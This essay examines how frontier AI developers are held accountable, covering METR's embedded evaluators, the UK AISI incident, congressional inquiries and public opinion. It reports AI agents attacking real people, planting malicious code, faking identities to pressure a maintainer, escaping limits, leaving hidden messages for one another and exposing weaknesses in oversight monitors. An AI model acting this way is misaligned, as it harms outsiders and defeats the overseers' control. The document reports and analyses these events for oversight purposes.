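A tribunal for AI researchers would also need a standard to enforce. A medical tribunal can judge a doctor against a competent colleague because doctors mostly agree on what competent treatment looks like. AI safety researchers do not yet agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and an early licensing exam might entrench whichever methods the first examiners preferred. That is a good reason to delay licensing, but a rule against misreporting test results would not have to wait until researchers agree on methods.

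### METR's six staff at Anthropic

The closest substitute for peer review is Anthropic's agreement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

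METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still make METR remove information in categories the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into these categories. METR may tell readers that it considers a redaction unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

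Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in September to let reviewers work freely, but until at least 5 October they were seeking strict limits on what reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). They feared that reviewers would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the reviewers. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms.

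### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to resident bank examiners, officials who work permanently inside the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but METR has far less power. In the United States, many of these examiners work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a public supervisor. Federal law lets them inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the Office can remove executives or order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR cannot compel answers or stop a model, and it can stay only as long as Anthropic wants it there. Partly for this reason, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) unequivocally concludes that it is not.

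METR's one advantage is that it can publish its reports. American bank supervisors keep their examination reports confidential, so customers rarely learn what the examiners found. A critical METR report could influence Anthropic's customers and investors, or a regulator with the power to act. Bovens's audit office has the same kind of indirect influence.

The Comptroller's office also gets its funding from compulsory fees on the banks it supervises. Industry money is less of a problem when the company cannot choose its examiner or cancel the arrangement. But even examiners with legal powers can miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office while dozens of federal examiners were working at the bank.

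### What METR has found

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which bears on the risk of recursive self-improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

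METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the confidential version, it gave a best estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but outsiders could not have known how close to two Anthropic believed the speed-up was.

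In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed-up. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR began this assessment two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The narrower redaction categories announced in October might let METR publish more next time, though many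 of the same details could still fall within them.

METR's criticism has led Anthropic to change its risk reporting. Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model between the two versions that METR (2026) reviewed in February and March. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of the company's models automating research, and expected Anthropic to amend that report too. No developer is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model because of a METR finding.

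### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Altman had also pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes narrower access. Four organisations each investigate an agreed topic and get the models, code, data and staff time that OpenAI considers necessary for it.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
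| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and probably the systems that monitor its models | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
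| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been down for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If it had no access to those logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the outage, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

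OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that the company's principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. Such delays are normal in computer security, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But if OpenAI released a model during the delay, the public would learn of the problem only after the release decision had been made.

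Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work, since Goodfire's main readers are the people it is assessing.

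The limited scope matters because the July intrusion into Hugging Face started with a test that OpenAI's staff had seen no need to stop. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, dated two days before the break-in began. Apollo had examined the model for deception and sabotage, so its assessment could not have revealed how OpenAI's staff would respond to an alert. An evaluator who can look around the company has a better chance of finding a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

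None of the four appears to have published results from these pilots by early December. METR's earlier visits to OpenAI were shorter but have produced reports. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described what three researchers learned about the Hugging Face intrusion in six days on site. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses. These findings are easier to act on than a conclusion that a model is too dangerous to release, because a developer can usually fix such weaknesses without giving up the model.

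### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with professional expertise, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI in the United States, it tests models before release. It cannot compel a developer to provide a model or act on its findings, so its position on access is much like METR's. Unlike METR, it works for ministers who answer to Parliament.

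In July 2026 AISI had to explain its own conduct. It was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when they had access to the open internet and some safety filters were switched off. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Investigators found 19 cases in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

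AISI's mistakes contributed to this. It had set up some tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they believed the models' training made such an instruction unnecessary.

AISI disclosed the incident within nine days of noticing the data transfers, and Dunton covered it on 6 August (*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, 2026). In October AISI published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

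Responsibility was therefore divided between the developer that trained the model and the evaluator that removed its safeguards and connected it to the internet. Each published an account, but AISI investigated its own part. After an air accident, a separate body would investigate both the airline and the manufacturer. Ministers and parliamentary committees can at least question AISI. METR, which disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026, answers mainly to its board and funders. Neither organisation belongs to a profession that could discipline an evaluator for a careless test.

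### Resignation as a substitute for a tribunal

Some researchers have used the only sanction they control, resignation. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Public attention to AI risk then surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

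On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the EU's scientific panel, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed this advice, developers would lose skills they need and find it harder to present themselves as responsible, and those who left could speak more freely. But each developer would keep training models, with fewer employees inclined to pause, and outsiders would lose colleagues inside who could tell them what to ask about. Paul Christiano's return to OpenAI, as a member of its safety committee, suggests that leaving need not be permanent.

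A resignation also gives the public very little to judge. Robinson knew how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, so his criticism deserves weight, but with the word "broken" he does not identify a decision others could examine. Other insiders assess the same situation differently. Hubinger, for example, also takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he considers current models low-risk and has stayed at Anthropic.

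A profession offers its members options besides obeying or leaving. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life. Boisjoly, by contrast, accepted that he had had his say once Thiokol's managers made their decision. California law now protects some employees of AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but it does not require them to report it.

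A profession can also organise a collective refusal. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology warned its members that they could lose their certification if they took part in executions by lethal injection. Because the warning applied to all its members, a prison could not solve the problem by hiring a different anaesthetist, whereas an AI company can usually replace a safety researcher who leaves.

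### Expert peers who depend on the developers

The best argument for relying on peers, which METR's findings support, is that few other people can follow the evidence. A judge could have compared the two versions of Anthropic's August report, but would have struggled to decide whether the indicators behind them were any good. But expertise did not remove the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that when METR varied one assumption about the difficulty of test questions, its benchmark estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

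These evaluators depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in a developer or depend on it financially or operationally. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has less need of fees from developers, but it still needs access from them to do its work.

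Personal ties are harder to avoid. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. Evaluators' career prospects create another conflict, because developers are among the main employers of people with their skills. A developer may also want to buy an evaluator. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor, and Goodfire turned the idea down.

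METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that dependence on the company has not silenced it. METR challenged Anthropic's reasoning in May and November, and told readers how much evidence was missing. But in November it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so Anthropic had no strong reason to end the arrangement. An evaluator that called a valuable model too dangerous to release would be much more likely to lose its access. People who work closely together can also gradually come to accept the same warning signs as normal, as Vaughan saw at NASA.

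Governments cannot easily avoid these problems by hiring their own experts, because they draw on the same small group. METR is a partner of AISI, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. Governments could, however, make evaluators less dependent on developers' permission. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If METR had a legal right of entry, it could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its access. Someone would then have to decide which organisations were competent and independent enough to hold that right, and AI research has no professional body that could certify them.

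## Congress, voters and public opinion

Only a legislature could give outside evaluators a legal right to enter a developer's offices. Legislators can also question developers directly, and unlike METR's staff or a commerce secretary, they have to win elections. Voters can hold members of Congress responsible for the laws they pass or fail to pass, but an AI developer answers to Congress only when a committee summons or investigates it, or when Congress passes a law that binds it.

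A congressional committee can subpoena documents or testimony, and prosecutors can charge a witness who defies the subpoena or lies. But the majority party controls the committees. In 2026 Republicans held both chambers, so Democrats could write letters and ask for hearings but could not force anyone to reply.

### Twenty-three questions for OpenAI

The longest list of questions about the Hugging Face intrusion came from members without that power. On 10 August 2026, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 23 numbered questions, many in several parts (Casar, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the incident, and gave it two weeks to respond.

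The members asked when OpenAI could have stopped the agents and what that would have required. Returning to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, they asked what the company was doing to comply with its own framework now that its models could clearly work independently for long periods. Last, they asked what OpenAI still did not know about the incident.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It said its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It also referred the House Democrats to a conference talk, a blog post and several technical reports, including METR's. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the request, called the response "insufficient" and sent a second letter listing what was missing (Casar, 2026).

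| What the members asked for | What OpenAI had provided, according to Casar |
|---|---|
| The logs of the incident | Nothing; outside investigators had seen some of the data under supervision |
| How many times its models had reached the internet without permission | A footnote mentioning earlier activity in May and June, with no count |
| Whether monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported | Neither a confirmation nor a denial |
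| How it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, when, and who decided | No answer |
| Whether it had told the police or any government agency | No agency named |
| The instructions and scoring incentives it gave the agents | Descriptions in published reports, but not the originals |
| Whether it would pursue self-improving AI before it had guardrails against a recurrence | No answer |

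Rep. Greg Casar set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic received a similar letter about its own escaped agents, and its response was no better. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by Casar's office, reports that Anthropic failed to fully answer most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

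OpenAI had some reason to withhold the logs, which might have shown other attackers how to repeat the intrusion or exposed Hugging Face's data. The members had also asked for public release rather than a confidential copy. These reasons do not explain why the company could not say how many incidents there had been or give the date of a classification. In October the European AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for much the same list of escapes, but unlike the members, it could fine them for refusing.

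### The Senate hearing of 30 September

Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had left nearly 20,000 messages for one another on an abandoned German website. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had ever rejected one of the committee's recommendations. A public answer would have done much to settle whether the committee is an effective check.

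Blumenthal's letter also shows how little solid information the senators had. Citing the New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research data on one week of the operation. Seven days earlier, Casar had written that the investigators could examine the two and a half weeks from 26 June to 13 July.

The other letter, from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, opened a formal investigation. Hawley chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, so unlike Casar he could call a hearing. He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and of recklessly continuing its tests, according to the Deccan Chronicle, and demanded internal records and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation from Anthropic the day before, and Hawley cited recent warnings about the existential risk of AI to support the inquiry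 (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

Hawley held the hearing on 30 September. He said Altman had declined his invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An invitation, unlike a subpoena, leaves that choice to the witness. In July Altman had been due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, in person (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Such a meeting may inform one senator, but the public cannot hear the questions or compare the answers with what the company says later.

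The senators instead questioned a law professor, Chris Painter of METR, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research nonprofit. Kokotajlo said that there had been several rogue groups of agents and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). These witnesses could criticise OpenAI's account but could not give one on its behalf, so the hearing informed the senators without completing Bovens's debating stage.

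Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that would make developers pay for damage their agents cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Within days, New York's city council, a much less powerful body, managed to question representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google together. They struggled to give assurances about safety, according to 650 KENI's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a brief summary produced partly with AI.

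### Altman's testimony in 2023

Altman had testified more willingly on 16 May 2023, under oath, before a Senate judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. He recommended safety standards, independent audits and an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away" and ensure compliance with the standards.

One exchange shows how much such a hearing depends on the questioner. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman then told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could "go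 quite wrong".

Congress did not create such an agency, and Altman later changed his advice. In May 2025 he told the Senate commerce committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thought Altman had adapted to a new administration that wanted to build AI faster. Axios (2025) reported a dramatic shift in Congress towards little or no regulation, and Fortune (2025) reported that members treated Altman deferentially. Amy Klobuchar said she had never heard of AI "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots present as fact, and seemed satisfied with his reply that "users are smart".

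Congress asked much better questions in 2026. Blumenthal's letter asked how design changes in GPT-6 Astra would affect OpenAI's ability to read the model's reasoning, a far more technical question than the earlier ones about jobs. But his footnotes cite METR, newspapers and safety researchers' posts on social media, so Congress learned about the incident largely from what OpenAI had let outsiders see and what other researchers happened to find.

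### The technical office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technical staff in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed the office. OTA published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding OTA. The office then had about 140 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year.

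Besides objecting to the cost of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), critics complained that its studies could take two years, by which time Congress might already have voted. A study of a frontier model that took that long would also be out of date when published, but OTA's staff could brief members while a study was under way. Some Republicans also thought the office favoured Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

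Members of Congress now get technical advice from the Congressional Research Service, which answers their questions and summarises policy, and from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Some members also host scientists and engineers on fellowships, which outside foundations often fund.

Others arrange their own experts. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026 with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). All three know the subject well, but Hinton and Tegmark are among the best-known people warning about AI, and Sanders was about to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence.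 A sceptical senator could reasonably want to hear from somebody Sanders had not chosen. OTA's board was designed to avoid this problem.

A revived Office of Technology Assessment would have helped members of Congress write questions and recognise evasive answers, but Congress would still have needed a subpoena or a new law to make OpenAI hand over the logs.

### Anthropic writes a bill

Congress was considering several such laws by the autumn. Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Republican, were negotiating a proposal that might require government approval for some models. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced a bipartisan bill that would impose safety duties on frontier developers, while Sanders and Casar wanted to pause the most advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules (White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*). Another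 bill would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after a serious incident. None appears to have become law by early December.

Developers tried to influence what Congress would pass. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate commerce committee's talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published the text on 16 October.

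Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

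The court requirement would have given Anthropic the hearing it lacked in June, when Howard Lutnick stopped two of its models with a private letter. But it would also make a veto very hard to use. The government would struggle, like the November plaintiffs, to prove an unprecedented harm, and it would also have to show that the harm was imminent, which could be impossible even for a model that was too dangerous to sell.

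A company is entitled to propose legislation, and its knowledge is useful. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for such bills, said that Congress "really can't do it without members of the industry". The problem with Anthropic's draft is that Congress would have judged the company by a standard taken from the company itself, without voters knowing. A month earlier, more than a dozen advocacy groups had asked the Senate to ensure that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI (2026)). After Politico's report, outsiders could at least argue about the text, and Anthropic changed its position within days.

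### Election spending and the midterms

The AI industry also spends money to influence who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, supports candidates who want a single, light set of federal rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored his state's frontier AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

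Campaign money from the AI industry makes legislators partly answerable to the developers they oversee. A committee member who questions a developer harshly may find its executives funding an opponent at the next election, and one who depends on a developer's money may avoid questioning it. The two industry-funded groups wanted different laws, so the industry did not push candidates in only one direction, and voters could still reject the candidates it supported. But both groups got their money from people and companies that the winners would have to oversee, and people harmed by AI had no fund of comparable size.

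The midterm elections of 3 November could not change who can summon a developer until January 2027, when new members take their seats. The majority party in each chamber then controls its committees and their subpoenas. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expected tougher proposals to get a more serious hearing if Democrats won at least one chamber, and thought some might become loyalty tests in the party's 2028 presidential primary. On 25 November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after Axios reported on internal safety alarms at AI companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

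### What the polls found

Candidates had reason to think that such demands would be popular. In a poll published on 8 October, AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

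The three quarters of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about extinction do not necessarily expect it. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can honestly be "somewhat concerned" that it could happen. Questions that ask people to choose between two goods are more useful to a legislator. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. But Gallup did not tell respondents how much slower development would be, or which rules would cause the delay.

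In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, 91 per cent of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The employees had seen more evidence, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depended on rapid progress.

An opinion poll is not a forum in Bovens's sense. Developers do not have to explain anything to the respondents, who cannot ask for the logs or reject an excuse. Respondents give their views on AI in general rather than judging what OpenAI did in June, and their answers have no particular consequence. A poll can still influence a forum. Guthrie, who opposes limits that might help China, said that Congress had to "hear from constituents" about AI.

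### Asking people after they have studied the question

A *citizens' assembly* or *deliberative poll* comes closer to a forum. Organisers choose a group of ordinary people who together resemble the population, give them balanced information, let them question experts, and ask for their views after they have discussed the subject.

In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll for Meta with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a questionnaire before and after reading briefing material, discussing it online in small groups and putting questions to experts. A control group answered the questionnaire without taking part in the discussions, so that the researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from that of the news. Participants became more positive about AI's effects. Most also found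 it acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans or use past conversations, as long as users knew about it.

Meta said the results would inform its work but did not promise to follow them. It also chose the subject, which was how chatbots should behave, not whether anyone should build more powerful ones. That year Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, without giving them expert briefings. It later added one of their principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used to train Claude. The public therefore had a small influence on a frontier model, but Anthropic decided how much.

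Taiwan's government gave participants more influence. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. It selected a representative group of about 450 volunteers, who discussed remedies online in groups of about ten. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has said that more than 85 per cent supported the resulting proposals. In July the legislature passed a law that made platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses from fraudulent advertisements.

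Many of Taiwan's participants had seen the fraud they were discussing on their own phones. An assembly on catastrophic risk would have to judge something nobody has experienced, and most of the experts who could brief it have worked for a developer or campaigned against one. It could see a developer's unpublished tests only if the developer agreed or a law required disclosure.

### The people who would bear the risk

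The case for letting the public decide starts from the fact that the victims of an AI catastrophe would include people who had no part in building the system and never agreed to the danger. AI researchers have no special authority to decide for everyone else whether faster medical research justifies a 25 per cent chance of disaster, Amodei's estimate, because that is not a technical question. The source of the public's right to decide is a matter of theory, but few people would let an airline's engineers choose what chance of a crash passengers should accept.

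The main objection is that voters and most legislators cannot tell whether 25 per cent is even roughly right. They might ban something safe because of a frightening headline, or allow something dangerous because a chatbot they use every day seems harmless. Elected officials also disagree about basic facts. In September 2026, while Sanders was trying to stop superintelligence, Trump's adviser David Sacks called the idea that humanity would go extinct a "hoax". An election cannot settle which of them is right. A pause could also harm voters by delaying a treatment that some of them need.

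This objection is much stronger against letting voters estimate a risk than against letting them set a limit on it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, consulted the public and then set a goal that possible accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers work out whether a given plant meets that goal. Nobody can yet do the same calculation for a frontier model, so a numerical limit would be hard to enforce. A legislature could still decide what a developer must show and who checks it.

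Developers are also partly responsible for the public's ignorance. Voters cannot consider how often models have escaped if OpenAI and Anthropic will not tell Congress. A legislature can require the companies to report the number without understanding how a model works. The mismatch between those who vote and those at risk is harder to fix. Congress answers to Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people a global catastrophe would threaten.

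## Which forums have the expertise and the right to judge catastrophic risk

Long before frontier models existed, political scientists disagreed about whether politicians could control technical experts. In 1940 Carl Friedrich, a Harvard professor, argued that much government work had become too technical for a legislature to direct in advance or judge afterwards. He wrote that a responsible official should respond to both public feeling and technical knowledge, and that only fellow experts could tell whether the official had ignored that knowledge.

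Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied in 1941 that officials who answer mainly to their colleagues and their own consciences will end up deciding for themselves what the public needs. He wanted elected representatives to tell officials what to do, in as much detail as was technically feasible, and to correct or dismiss anyone who disobeyed.

Friedrich's argument holds only if experts criticise one another and do not all share the same mistaken assumption. If Vaughan was right about NASA, a whole group of engineers can get used to a danger. Finer's argument depends on politicians knowing what to forbid. No legislature could have banned AI agents from leaving messages for one another before anyone knew they might, and OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of those messages in July 2026.

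Both men were writing about civil servants, whom a government hires and can dismiss. The staff of an AI developer work for a private company, so it is less obvious why any outsider should have the right to judge them.

### Those who gave the power and those who bear the risk

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of who may judge the powerful. Under the *delegation* model, the powerful answer to whoever entrusted them with power. Under the *participation* model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. Democratic elections satisfy both models, because the voters who choose a government also live under its laws. The models conflict at the World Bank, which governments created and fund, but whose policies most affect poor people in borrowing countries. A bank official can satisfy a delegator, such as the US treasury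 secretary, while ignoring everyone the policy harms.

The delegation model fits frontier developers badly. Their executives received their power from shareholders or, at OpenAI, partly from a foundation. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm benefits at the expense of outsiders, so accountability to shareholders can't replace accountability to those outsiders. A developer could follow its board's instructions, break no law and still expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to.

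The participation model explains why those people have a claim, but it is hard to put into practice. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, everyone who buys petrol could demand a say in the decisions of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. A risk of human extinction removes part of this difficulty because it threatens everyone, but there is no world electorate through which everyone could decide. A national legislature represents only some of the people at risk, and even democratic states tend to favour their own citizens over foreigners.

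Campaign groups often claim to speak for the public, but nobody elected them, and they can be wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from sinking the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation. It later admitted it had greatly overestimated how much oil was on board.

Grant and Keohane, unlike Bovens, do not count a veto as accountability. They class it among the "checks and balances" that prevent a decision. Accountability in their sense always comes after the decision, although the fear of punishment may deter people beforehand. Nobody could punish a developer after human extinction, so for the largest risks a forum's right to judge is of little use unless the forum can use it before the developer acts.

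### Contributing to a field and following it

The people with the best claim to judge may not understand the evidence. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, keep two questions apart: who should take part in a technical decision because of what they know, and who should take part because they have a stake in it. Both are sociologists who study scientists, and they start from what they themselves had to learn in order to do so. They distinguish three levels:

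- *No expertise* is where a sociologist starts in an unfamiliar field.
- *Interactional expertise* is enough knowledge to hold a useful conversation with the field's researchers and analyse what they do.
- *Contributory expertise* is enough to add to the research.

A body that oversees AI developers mainly needs the second level, interactional expertise. An official who could not train a model may still know which test results to request and notice when an engineer has avoided a question. But people acquire this expertise by spending time with those who do the work, and most people who build frontier models are employees of the companies under review. Officials need contact with these employees to learn enough, but after years among them might come to see the risks as the employees do.

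Collins and Evans give scientists no special authority outside their own specialism. On their view, a Nobel prize winner in physics who signs a letter about AI does so as a citizen. People without qualifications can also be experts through experience. One of their examples is sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident landed in 1986. The farmers knew things about their flocks that government scientists needed to know but didn't. Similarly, a hospital's computer staff may know better than any AI researcher how long the hospital could cope after a cyberattack.

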